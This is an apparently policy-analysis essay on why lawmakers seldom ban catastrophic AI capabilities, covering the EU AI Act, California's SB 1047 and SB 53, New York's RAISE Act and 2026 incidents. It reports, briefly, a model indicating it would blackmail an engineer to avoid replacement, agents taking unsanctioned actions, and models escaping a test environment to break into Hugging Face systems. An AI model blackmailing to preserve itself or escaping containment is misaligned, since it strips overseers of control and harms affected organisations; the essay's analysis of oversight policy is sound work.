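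Aviation has had a confidential system for reporting near misses for decades. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) describes it as mature, but finds practices in healthcare AI and content moderation less standardised. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI. Companies have little reason to report near misses voluntarily. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users, and Casper and colleagues note that Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing a report on what went wrong.

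### The case for waiting for evidence

Many people think governments should not restrict a technology because of calculations like the one comparing A and B. Casper and colleagues quote several of them. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on advanced models, he said that the state's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that it is not meaningful to estimate the probability of a catastrophe from highly advanced AI, because "we have no past data to calibrate our predictions". If they are right, the 1 per cent in the example has no basis and cannot support the conclusion that B matters more than A.

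This is a strong objection to any particular number but a weaker argument for doing nothing, since people who can't estimate a probability can't know that it is below 0.1 per cent either. But the critics can reply that this reasoning would justify fear of almost anything, because anyone could make an imaginary disaster look more important than a real harm by assuming it would do enough damage. Wiener's warning about the endless supply of scenarios supports them. Governments need some evidence to decide which catastrophes deserve their attention.

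Casper and colleagues answer that the existing evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose, some effects are much easier to measure than others, and there is no data on events that have never happened. They also compare calls for more evidence with the tactics of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, and point out that five of the seventeen people who signed a prominent article in favour of evidence-based AI policy had industry ties that it did not disclose. Those ties should be disclosed, but they don't show that the article is wrong.

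The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The article asked for a high standard of evidence only for "highly committal" policies. Casper and colleagues mainly want governments to adopt rules that produce evidence, such as requirements to document and report risks. A government could accept both positions by requiring little evidence before it mandates model testing and much more before it imposes a ban.

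Policymakers have to agree on what counts as evidence for a ban. Wiener argues that the best reason to act early against rare catastrophes is that nobody can learn about them from experience, not simply that they are uncertain. If only incidents count as evidence, a ban will come too late for the first catastrophe, and perhaps for any. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, instead wants regulators to understand the marginal risk, meaning the danger that AI adds to what people can already do with existing computer systems. Researchers can study that without waiting for victims, for example with the uplift tests mentioned in the EU's code of practice. The Commission's review used no such tests.

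Even good evidence of a danger would not justify every ban. In the example, a ban that eliminated B would be worth having only if the resulting losses to society, including the value of any lost medicines and research, were less than 10,000 a year.

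## Rules on catastrophic risk made without a catastrophe

Governments regulate some AI risks before any incident has occurred. Several laws address AI-assisted pandemics or AI systems that escape human control, although neither has happened. The European Union, South Korea, California and New York regulate the most powerful AI models because of harm they might do one day. Legislators in California and New York also voted to forbid the release of models that are too dangerous, but the governors of both states got rid of the bans, and the rules that survive mostly require plans and reports.

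### Duties above a computing threshold

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. Member governments were already discussing such rules when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Its abilities and popularity made the subject urgent for legislators, though it had caused no disaster. Parliament voted for binding duties in June 2023. In November, France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead, but the final deal in December kept the duties and added stricter ones for models with "systemic risk".

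The EU AI Act defines systemic risks as dangers that come from the capabilities of the most powerful models and could spread through the many products built on them, affecting public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Stricter duties apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025). *Article 55* of the Act requires providers to evaluate these models. Providers must also notify the Commission, reduce the risks and report incidents, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

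These duties set no level of danger at which a provider has to stop. But since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand access to a model, require safeguards, and fine the provider up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The maximum for breaking an Article 5 ban is 7 per cent. The Commission can also tell a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, in effect banning models one at a time. It does not seem eager to use this power, as the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical talks with providers as "a first tool of choice".

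South Korea's AI Basic Act has a higher threshold and weaker penalties. The National Assembly passed it in December 2024, after a cross-party agreement, to make the country's AI industry more competitive, according to MLex's *South Korea's landmark AI law to go into full force as planned* (2026). Operators of very large systems have to identify, assess and reduce risks. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* lists the criteria for these systems, which include more than 10²⁶ operations in training, state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad effect on fundamental rights.

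Jie (2026) reported in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* that when the law took effect in January 2026, the government believed no model anywhere met these criteria. A company that ignores an order to correct a violation can be fined at most 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least a year. Three months before passing this law, the same Assembly had made watching a sexual deepfake punishable by up to three years in prison.

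### California's vetoed ban

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). Its author was the state senator Scott Wiener, who is not the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener. The bill covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million. It barred a developer from releasing such a model, or using it for anything beyond training and testing, if there was an "unreasonable risk" that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Critical harms were:

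- mass casualties from a CBRN weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- damage on the same scale from a model acting with limited human oversight, in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it
- other harms of comparable severity

The bill did not count harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. This standard was close to marginal risk, which the investor Martin Casado wants regulators to use. Developers would also have needed a way to shut a model down completely, a yearly outside audit from 2026, and a system for reporting safety incidents within 72 hours. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the fine for a first offence could have reached 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training.

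No incident prompted SB 1047. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) says SB 1047 responded to many experts' warnings of catastrophic harms. Scott Wiener told the public broadcaster KQED that people were already trying to cause such harms, and that large AI models could make this easier.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, while a large model would face strict standards even for its most basic functions. This is a fair criticism of the size threshold, but it could equally justify a broader law. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the alternative, restricting what people may do with dangerous systems after their release, gives the state no way to enforce its rules.

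Newsom's veto message is some of the best evidence for the neglect claim. He agreed that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" but still rejected a bill that would have applied that principle. He also noted that he had signed more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" of AI in the previous 30 days. Lobbying may explain the veto just as well as the lack of victims does, since OpenAI, Google and Meta had all opposed the bill.

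### SB 53 and the near misses it leaves out

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, which reported in June 2025, and Scott Wiener wrote a new bill based on its recommendations. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* calls it the first state law specifically about the safety and transparency of the most advanced models. The Assembly committee described the bill as "very light-touch". Developers have to publish how they manage catastrophic risk, but the law doesn't set a standard for how well they must manage it. It mainly forbids materially false or misleading statements about the risk.

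Legislators had weakened SB 53 to reduce opposition. They dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. They also narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that result in harm, which excludes most near misses. If thieves steal the weights of a frontier model (the numbers that make up the trained system), the developer has to report the theft only if someone dies or is injured. SB 1047 would have required a report if the theft demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm.

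The committee was persuaded that the risks were worth regulating even without victims. Its analysis cites a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which students used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour. It also cites researchers who changed a drug-design program to reward toxicity and got 40,000 potential chemical weapons in six hours. In another test, Anthropic's Claude 4 indicated that it would blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. An earlier version of the bill had passed the state Senate 37 to 0. The experiments were apparently enough to support disclosure, though a ban based on similar evidence had failed a year earlier.

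### New York's ban, signed and then removed

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025), known as the RAISE Act, which would bar large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so "would create an unreasonable ...". Critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of damage, caused by a CBRN weapon or by serious crimes that a model committed without meaningful human intervention. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The bill's text does not mention an incident that prompted it.

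Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that legislators rewrite it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected to broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The New York Law Journal (2025) reported that technology companies had pressed their views aggressively.

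Hochul signed the new version on 27 March 2026. It removes the ban on deployment and reduces the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. The replacement text, published by the New York State Senate, copies much of SB 53, including its narrow definition of an incident. New York kept a reporting deadline of 72 hours, shorter than California's 15 days. From January 2027 large developers may not operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement, but the statement identifies the company's owners and offices, and the requirement does not depend on how dangerous the model is. Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds that companies can be fined for breaking their own published frameworks. A company's voluntary promise not to release a dangerous model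 could therefore become enforceable, although the company can rewrite it.

Seven months later, Hochul signed the law that forbids chatbots from flattering minors but does not define flattery. She evidently tolerated more vagueness when bereaved parents were asking for the rule. But the chatbot law is less of a threat to companies, which can turn off flattery for children and keep selling their chatbots, whereas the original RAISE Act could have kept a model off the market altogether.

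| Rule | What prompted it | What it forbids | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for models with systemic risk | Debate about general-purpose AI, which ChatGPT made urgent | No capability, but the Commission can seek a model's withdrawal | Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports |
| California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Expert warnings | Release or use of a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Shutdown capability, audits, incident reports |
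| California's SB 53, 2025 | The veto and an expert report | False or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Published safety framework, incident reports |
| New York's RAISE Act as passed, 2025 | No incident named | Deployment of a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Safety protocol, incident reports |
| New York's RAISE Act as amended, 2026 | The governor's objections | False or misleading statements; operating without a disclosure statement | Published safety framework, incident reports |
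| South Korea's AI Basic Act, 2024 | Industrial policy | No capability | Risk assessment and reduction |

### Blinding lasers and human cloning

Outside AI, governments have sometimes banned a technology before it did much harm. In October 1995, at a treaty conference on conventional weapons in Vienna, they adopted the *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*. It forbids the use and transfer of laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently. No army had used them on a large scale, but a Chinese company was marketing one and the United States was developing others.

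Specialists had done much of the work in advance. The International Committee of the Red Cross had been holding expert meetings on blinding laser weapons since 1989, and Human Rights Watch publicised the weapons programmes. The ban could also be added to negotiations already under way at the review conference. Armies gave up little, because they could still use lasers to measure distances and aim weapons, and the ban excused blindness that such uses caused incidentally. The danger was vivid even before anyone was harmed, since anyone can imagine being blinded.

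A demonstration prompted new rules on human cloning, as an incident might have. Scottish scientists announced in February 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. Within two weeks President Clinton barred federal funding for cloning human beings. California passed a five-year ban that year, and in January 1998 the Council of Europe opened a protocol against human cloning for signature, though nobody had cloned a person. Germany had already banned human cloning in 1990, so Dolly probably sped up rules that many countries would have adopted eventually.

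Although hardly anyone defended cloning babies, the United States never passed a federal ban on human cloning. The House voted for one in 2001 and again in 2003, but the Senate could not agree because the ban also covered cloning embryos for medical research, which patients' groups and scientists valued and some senators wanted to protect.

This suggests that the obstacle to an AI ban depends on what is being banned. Few people want a machine to decide on its own to launch nuclear weapons, so a ban on that resembles the laser protocol. A ban on models with dangerous biological knowledge resembles the American cloning bill, because the same knowledge helps researchers develop vaccines. It would also be harder to enforce than a ban on laser weapons or human cloning, because a dangerous model is much harder to recognise than a laser weapon or a cloned child.

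### Four warnings in 2026

Four events in 2026 tested whether lawmakers respond to warnings when there are no victims the public can name. In April Anthropic restricted its model Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, citing a leap in hacking ability. In July the UK AI Security Institute disclosed that AI agents had taken unsanctioned actions in tests. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

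Congress considered proposals in this period but passed no law. In June the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft that would set national rules and override some state laws (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). On 23 July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk from the developers of the most advanced models. The duties would vary with the developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

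The four events probably did little to bring about the FRONTIER Act. According to Cooley, the White House was already urging Congress to override state AI laws in March, before Anthropic restricted Mythos. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that the bill's text came from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act. Its supporters also wanted to spare companies a patchwork of state rules. Mythos may have helped persuade some members that audits were necessary, but the sponsors could have taken the idea from SB 1047. Separately, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework for "catastrophic" AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

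One of the few proposals for an actual prohibition came from Anthropic. In October the press obtained a draft bill that the company had been showing to members of Congress. The bill would let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control. Independent evaluators would have to report such a risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing their assessment, and the companies could pay those evaluators as long as the fee didn't depend on the results. A spokesperson quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) said the company had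 been advocating these ideas since June, so OpenAI's pause can't have inspired them.

Safety advocates objected that Anthropic's draft bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and the company promised to revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The backlash put Anthropic, long seen as the company that promoted safety, on the defensive (Gold, 2026, *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash*). The word "imminent" explains the critics' worry. A 1 per cent chance of disaster each year might well be an "unreasonable" risk under SB 1047, but hardly anyone would call it "imminent". Still, a bill that lets the government block any model at all would go further than the laws of California and New York.

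Officials would have learned little about such events under existing state law. OpenAI's September event was probably not reportable under SB 53 unless the model had used deception, because nobody was hurt. The original RAISE Act would have fit the event much better, because it covered a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" if this was demonstrable evidence of increased risk.

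The attorneys general of the eight states that sued OpenAI in October added its rogue models to their complaints about harm to users. Lawyers may therefore find it easier to bring a warning without identifiable victims before a court when they can add it to a case that has identifiable victims.

Security agencies responded to the cryptography findings. The companies had informed the US government before the public, and The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked them to pause their cryptography research. Legislators have had no time to respond to the 5 December announcement. Eight months is also too short to judge the response to Mythos, since Congress took well over a year to pass each of the TAKE IT DOWN Act and the Oil Pollution Act.

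### Which state laws Washington would override

Federal attempts to override state AI laws show which rules politicians want to protect. President Trump's December 2025 order sought a "minimally burdensome" national standard, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order's plan for Congress exempted child-safety laws but made no similar exception for laws on catastrophic risk.

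The June draft from Obernolte and Trahan made a similar distinction. It would override state laws "related to AI development" for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). That phrase closely fits SB 53 and the RAISE Act. A rule that stops chatbots from encouraging children to keep secrets is mostly about how companies offer a product, so it would be more likely to survive. Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws.

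Politicians protected laws that responded to harm people had already suffered, and were willing to trade away laws passed before any harm had occurred. They had a respectable reason, since companies release the same frontier model nationwide and a federal law with audits would be stricter than California's. But Congress could override the state laws and replace them with something weaker. A safety group told Roll Call that the June draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

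### Other explanations for the gap

Another possible explanation for the shortage of bans is that existing law already covers the worst acts, as the European Commission said of malware. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, for example, outlaws biological weapons almost everywhere. Existing laws probably make a new ban seem less urgent, but the EU and Britain still banned tools that generate sexual images of children, even though such images were already illegal.

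Thresholds are difficult to define, as Newsom and Hochul both argued. The EU's computing threshold is a tenth of South Korea's, which apparently covered nothing when the law took effect. But both American bans used computing power only to select models, then applied a test of "unreasonable risk", the kind of open standard that courts know from negligence cases. The EU accepted similarly open wording when it required "reasonable and adequate" safeguards against nude deepfakes. However, an inspector can ask an image generator for a nude and look at the result, while testing whether a model would help to cause a pandemic requires indirect evidence. Newsom and Hochul's objection therefore has more force for catastrophic risk.

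Secrecy might also explain part of the gap, since Schwab and colleagues could not count unpublished rules. The reported request from the National Security Agency shows that officials can try to restrain a company without a public law. But secret rules can't explain why two governors removed bans that were already public.

Existing legal categories explain much about which AI uses get banned. Legislators writing a deepfake ban can borrow from laws on intimate images, but until a few years ago they had no definition of catastrophic risk to borrow. Now California's threshold of 50 people or $1 billion has been carried into New York's law and appears in Anthropic's draft. If the lack of a definition was the main obstacle, bans on catastrophic capabilities should become more common over the next few years, even without a disaster.

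These explanations are compatible, and neglect of risks without victims probably works through them. A governor who hears from companies about the cost of a ban, and from nobody who has been hurt, has little reason to accept a vague definition. Both legislatures had the foresight to pass the bans, so the lack of victims seems to have mattered most when one official could block the bill or demand changes.

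### The argument that the omission is reasonable

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor don't think the shortage of capability bans is a mistake. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they expect AI to transform society gradually, as electricity did, with people still in control. They argue that a model often can't distinguish a harmful request from a harmless one because it lacks the context. A phishing email, for example, may read like ordinary marketing. They therefore favour placing defences mainly elsewhere, such as in email filters, software updates and checks on laboratories that order DNA. They also argue that restricting powerful models to a few approved companies would concentrate power and leave society more fragile if one of them failed.

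This argument is hard to dispute where it says that email filters and software updates protect people whichever model an attacker uses, including a foreign or stolen one. But an attacker doesn't have to wait for the rest of the economy to adopt AI, so gradual adoption offers limited reassurance about weapons. Such defences also have to be in place before an attack, and a government that acts only after incidents will be as slow to pay for DNA screening as to restrict a model.

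Other critics think talk of AI catastrophe is itself harmful. When thousands of people signed an open letter in 2023 calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell replied that hypothetical risks distract from the harm AI companies already do, such as exploiting workers and spreading synthetic media. They wanted rules that make companies accountable for those practices.

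Some evidence contradicts the distraction argument. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported survey experiments with more than 10,000 people. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in the same session as the bills on known risks that Newsom signed, so work on one subject did not prevent work on the other. But surveys can't measure how legislators divide their time, and a bill on frontier models takes up hearing time that could have gone to another subject.

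The critics have a stronger point when they argue that companies can benefit from warning of catastrophe, by using the warning to influence the rules they will have to follow. Anthropic's draft would have overridden some state laws and set a high bar for blocking a model. But it also supported SB 53 when much of the industry opposed it. Legislators can take the warnings seriously without letting the companies that issue them define unacceptable risk.

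## Where AI safety advocates could put their effort

AI safety advocates, who work mainly to prevent an AI catastrophe, have seen two American bans on dangerous models pass a legislature, but neither survived. Their money, staff and goodwill among legislators are limited, so it matters which work they choose. Some join campaigns against harms that already have victims. Others draft laws for the next crisis, negotiate technical rules that few voters notice, or try to make catastrophe a public concern. They could now also push to extend the safeguards test in the EU's ban on nudification tools to more dangerous outputs.

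### Joining campaigns against visible harms

A campaign against deepfakes can bring safety advocates allies, contacts in parliament and perhaps a legal principle they can reuse. ControlAI, a British group that warns of human extinction from AI, ran one between December 2023 and June 2024. *Combatting deepfakes* (Miotti and Wasil, 2024) set out the group's proposal that everyone in the supply chain, from the few model developers to the billions of users, should have to show that they had taken reasonable steps to prevent deepfakes. This would have made the developers of general image models responsible too.

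ControlAI wrote draft bills for Britain and the United States, and its *Campaign Statement* offered MPs a ready-made amendment. Its *Campaign against Deepfakes* lists 64 British legislators as supporters, along with a coalition drawn mostly from outside the field of AI risk. The partners included the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and women's rights groups, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Combatting Deepfakes*. More than 300 people signed a related open letter (Brady 2024, *Over 300 global experts urge governments to tackle deepfake threats*), including Joy Buolamwini, known for exposing bias in face recognition, and Stuart Russell, who has long warned that people could lose control of AI.

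There is little evidence that ControlAI's campaign led Britain to create its later deepfake offences. The campaign had ended a year before the first of these laws passed, and ministers credited the ban on nudification tools to other people's work. The part of ControlAI's proposal most relevant to catastrophic risk was holding developers of general models responsible when users make deepfakes with them, and British law still does not clearly do this.

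Encode, an American youth organisation, has worked on both kinds of risk for longer. It co-sponsored California's SB 1047 and SB 53, the state's two bills on frontier models. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, the policy analyst Anton Leicht credits it with substantial progress on laws against child sexual abuse material. He thinks a group that speaks for a narrow constituency is less likely than a broad movement to drift from its aims, and that its mistakes would do less damage to the reputation of safety researchers.

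A deepfake law may also let legislators feel they have dealt with AI. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he pointed to the bills on known risks that he had just signed. Leicht's *Against Wake-Up Calls* warned in March 2025 that the first headline AI scandal might well concern deepfakes, and that politicians would then settle into positions that later shocks could hardly change. So far he seems too pessimistic about the United States. Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act two months after his essay, and its members were still writing bills about runaway models in the summer of 2026.

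Trust between the two camps may be a bigger problem. In *The siren song of AI safety*, Brian Chen urges people who care about present harms to resist the "AI safety" banner because he expects it to produce a technical bureaucracy that never questions how companies take people's data. ControlAI left the deepfake campaign after about seven months and now concentrates on superintelligence, meaning AI more intelligent than all of humanity combined. There is no sign that its partners objected, but allies who suspect a campaign is only a means to another end have reason to stay out of the next one.

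Joining a coalition makes most sense when its shared demand also bears on catastrophic risk, as developer responsibility does, and when safety advocates can stay involved until the law is enforced. Most of the leading nudification sites were still operating after the first day of the EU's ban. Advocates who use up their goodwill on such a law and leave after the vote may get only a symbolic victory.

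### Drafting laws for the next warning shot

Safety advocates call an incident a "warning shot" if it alerts people to a catastrophic danger without being a catastrophe itself. *Preparing for a warning shot*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that governments are bad at acting on forecasts, but after an incident advocates can ask them to respond to a demonstrated failure. As with any policy window, advocates can use this opportunity only if someone has already drafted the law.

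Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) applies this idea to treaties. The British foreign-policy institute recommends that governments agree on a draft's scope, main obligations and enforcement in advance, and leave the other parts modular so that negotiators can fit them to the crisis. Its example is the 2016 Kigali Amendment on hydrofluorocarbons, greenhouse gases used in refrigeration. An American-led draft was ready years before governments agreed to adopt one. No disaster prompted their agreement, so the case is better evidence for patience than for crisis planning. The 1986 Chernobyl accident is a closer parallel because it led to binding conventions on nuclear safety that Cold War tensions had blocked.

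On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, one of them unreleased, had escaped an internal test environment, reached the internet and broken into the production systems of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Two days later, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Lieu's office, the bill would require developers of the most advanced models to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action.

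The FRONTIER Act, whose text came from an earlier bill, appeared on the same day as the Kill Switch Act. Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) notes that Moran had already introduced a bill on reporting AI incidents in late June. Defense One's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026) reports that another Democrat, Suhas Subramanyam, tried in August to add rules on containing models to the FRONTIER Act.

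Congress therefore had drafts within days, but it did not pass a law. Senators Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune negotiated over a separate safety bill in September, but the talks had stalled by the end of the month, and Cruz said there was no agreement on the text (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). President Trump also remained opposed to regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). A shortage of drafts was evidently not the main obstacle. The blogger gabsherm similarly argues in *The Pre-Positioning Problem* that many organisations across the field already write frameworks for AI law, but hardly anyone has worked out how to present them during a crisis.

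California did better with two bills introduced the year before. SB 813 requires a state agency to designate independent organisations to assess the risks of new frontier models, and AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reports that Newsom had signed both by 10 September. OpenAI endorsed them on 9 September, after they had passed the legislature. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, admitted in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) that the company had reconsidered some bills after a recent jump in capabilities. Neither law contains SB 1047's shutdown duty.

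Waiting for warning shots is risky because people may not recognise them. Holly Elmore's *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry* (2025) imagines an AI system that kills several thousand intensive-care patients. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty update, and by the time investigators find the real cause, the public has lost interest. She argues that a warning shot works only if people already know what such an event would mean, can recognise it quickly and see what to do next. Leicht adds that police might mistake an AI-assisted cyberattack for the work of an unusually skilled gang. He wants policy organisations to get much better at tracing harms to AI, so they can do it while people are still paying attention.

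People can also become used to near misses. The pseudonymous writer Gwern argued, in a comment that a reader quoted under Elmore's essay, that "a 'warning shot' is a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Someone who sees a model fail to cause harm can conclude either that disaster was close or that the danger was exaggerated, and companies have an incentive to choose the second. NASA drew the second conclusion from the damaged seals before the Challenger disaster.

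The next incident may also come too late to help. *Warning shots*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, argues that a single AI incident could kill everyone. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* argues that even a smaller AI-assisted pandemic could leave governments too busy with its effects to regulate AI, while development continued. These are reasons not to rely on this strategy alone, but having a draft is just as worthwhile. Elmore tells people who hope for a warning shot that the preparatory work is what advocates should be doing anyway.

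A law drafted in advance can also address the wrong problem. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, the legal scholar Kate Klonick (2026) argues that self-serving hype about the Hugging Face break-in steers regulators towards the wrong fixes. It is probably better to let investigators establish the facts first, even though this uses up some of the time in which a law could pass. Drafting in advance therefore suits dangers whose cause will be obvious and for which supporters have already agreed on a single text. It also helps if a bill is already going through the legislature, as the Digital Omnibus was when the Grok scandal broke.

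### Working where few people are watching

Much of AI policy consists of standards, codes of practice and definitions that rarely make the news. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper would expect safety advocates to lose on these issues. His *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) compared the politics of corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, and found that managers usually got the rules they wanted as long as voters paid little attention. Managers knew more about the subject than legislators and journalists, officials relied on their advice, and politicians had few votes to gain by opposing them. Those advantages counted for less once the public cared about an issue, as it did about executive pay.

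Leicht recommends keeping rules on frontier AI away from public attention. In *Seductive Salience* (April 2026), he argued that such attention makes policy volatile, because legislators begin to respond to unemployment, inflation or anger at big companies instead of the merits of a rule. This matters most where a slightly wrong rule could be worse than none. In his view, the safety side has money, expertise and a good position in Washington, so this is not a contest between poor campaigners and a powerful industry.

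Results so far give some support to both quiet expert work and public pressure. Experts and stakeholders worked on the EU's voluntary code of practice with little public attention, and it includes one of the few proper tests of weapons uplift. But California's legislators removed most near misses from the reporting duty in SB 53 to reduce opposition, and there was no public outcry to stop them.

The European Commission's yearly review of the prohibited practices may be the easiest place to start. Advocates could ask the Commission to accept capability test results and reports of near misses as evidence alongside past incidents. This would not require new legislation. Few responses to the last consultation proposed new bans, so a few dozen well-documented submissions would stand out.

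Reporting of near misses is a more ambitious goal. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a system modeled on American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. Before releasing a frontier system, a company would write a "national security case", a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system poses no unacceptable threat. Any event that weakened a claim in that argument would count as an incident, and the company would have to report it to a government agency within 24 hours. The agency could investigate the causes and require every relevant company to improve its safeguards.

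This definition makes it possible to describe a near miss before it happens. If a company claims that its model can't help a non-expert break into a computer network, a single successful attempt in a test counts as one, whether or not anyone attacks a real network. The main limitation of Ortega's proposal is that it covers only systems already released to the public. It would exclude an unreleased model that escaped from a laboratory, though he notes that companies could write such cases earlier.

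OpenAI now supports a duty to notify organisations whose security its models breach during development or testing, if the models also gain material access to protected systems or confidential information. This would cover the Hugging Face break-in, but not a model that reached the internet and was stopped before it broke into anything. OpenAI also supports federal reporting of other serious incidents, which might include such a case, but it has not yet defined them. Safety advocates could usefully spend months on that definition.

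Leicht admits he is troubled that keeping an issue quiet to leave room for a compromise delays the public's say. He answers that elected officials should have a chance to find a solution, which voters can then judge. As a safeguard, officials could publish drafts and the names of people they consult, so that journalists and other groups could object even if few voters are interested.

Culpepper's theory suggests when advocacy out of public view can succeed. A government needs its own experts, as Britain has in its AI Security Institute, so that it does not depend on companies for facts. Divisions within the industry also help, as when Anthropic supported SB 53 and much of the industry opposed it. Companies need a reason to compromise. Leicht tells them to expect harsher rules once the public is angry if they refuse modest ones now, so this strategy depends partly on other people campaigning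 publicly.

### Making catastrophe a public issue

Most Americans and Britons already want AI regulation. A Quinnipiac poll reported in Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) found that 91 per cent of Americans want safety guardrails for AI and 74 per cent don't trust the leaders of AI companies. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that 89 per cent of Britons favour an independent regulator with real powers, yet a British AI bill has stalled. People can support a rule without caring enough to vote on it, so some campaigners are trying to make catastrophic risk a higher priority for voters.

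Warnings of extinction may not be the best way for AI safety advocates to prompt public action. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that such warnings have not produced lasting action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find exponential growth hard to grasp. When they tested messages on 1,063 people, concern about AI rose more when the messages described effects on jobs, relationships or mental health.

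Concern doesn't always lead to action. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* describes experiments in several countries that tested political messages about the economic effects of AI. The messages changed participants' policy preferences but made them less likely to take part in political action. Those messages were about jobs, so the result may not apply to messages about catastrophe.

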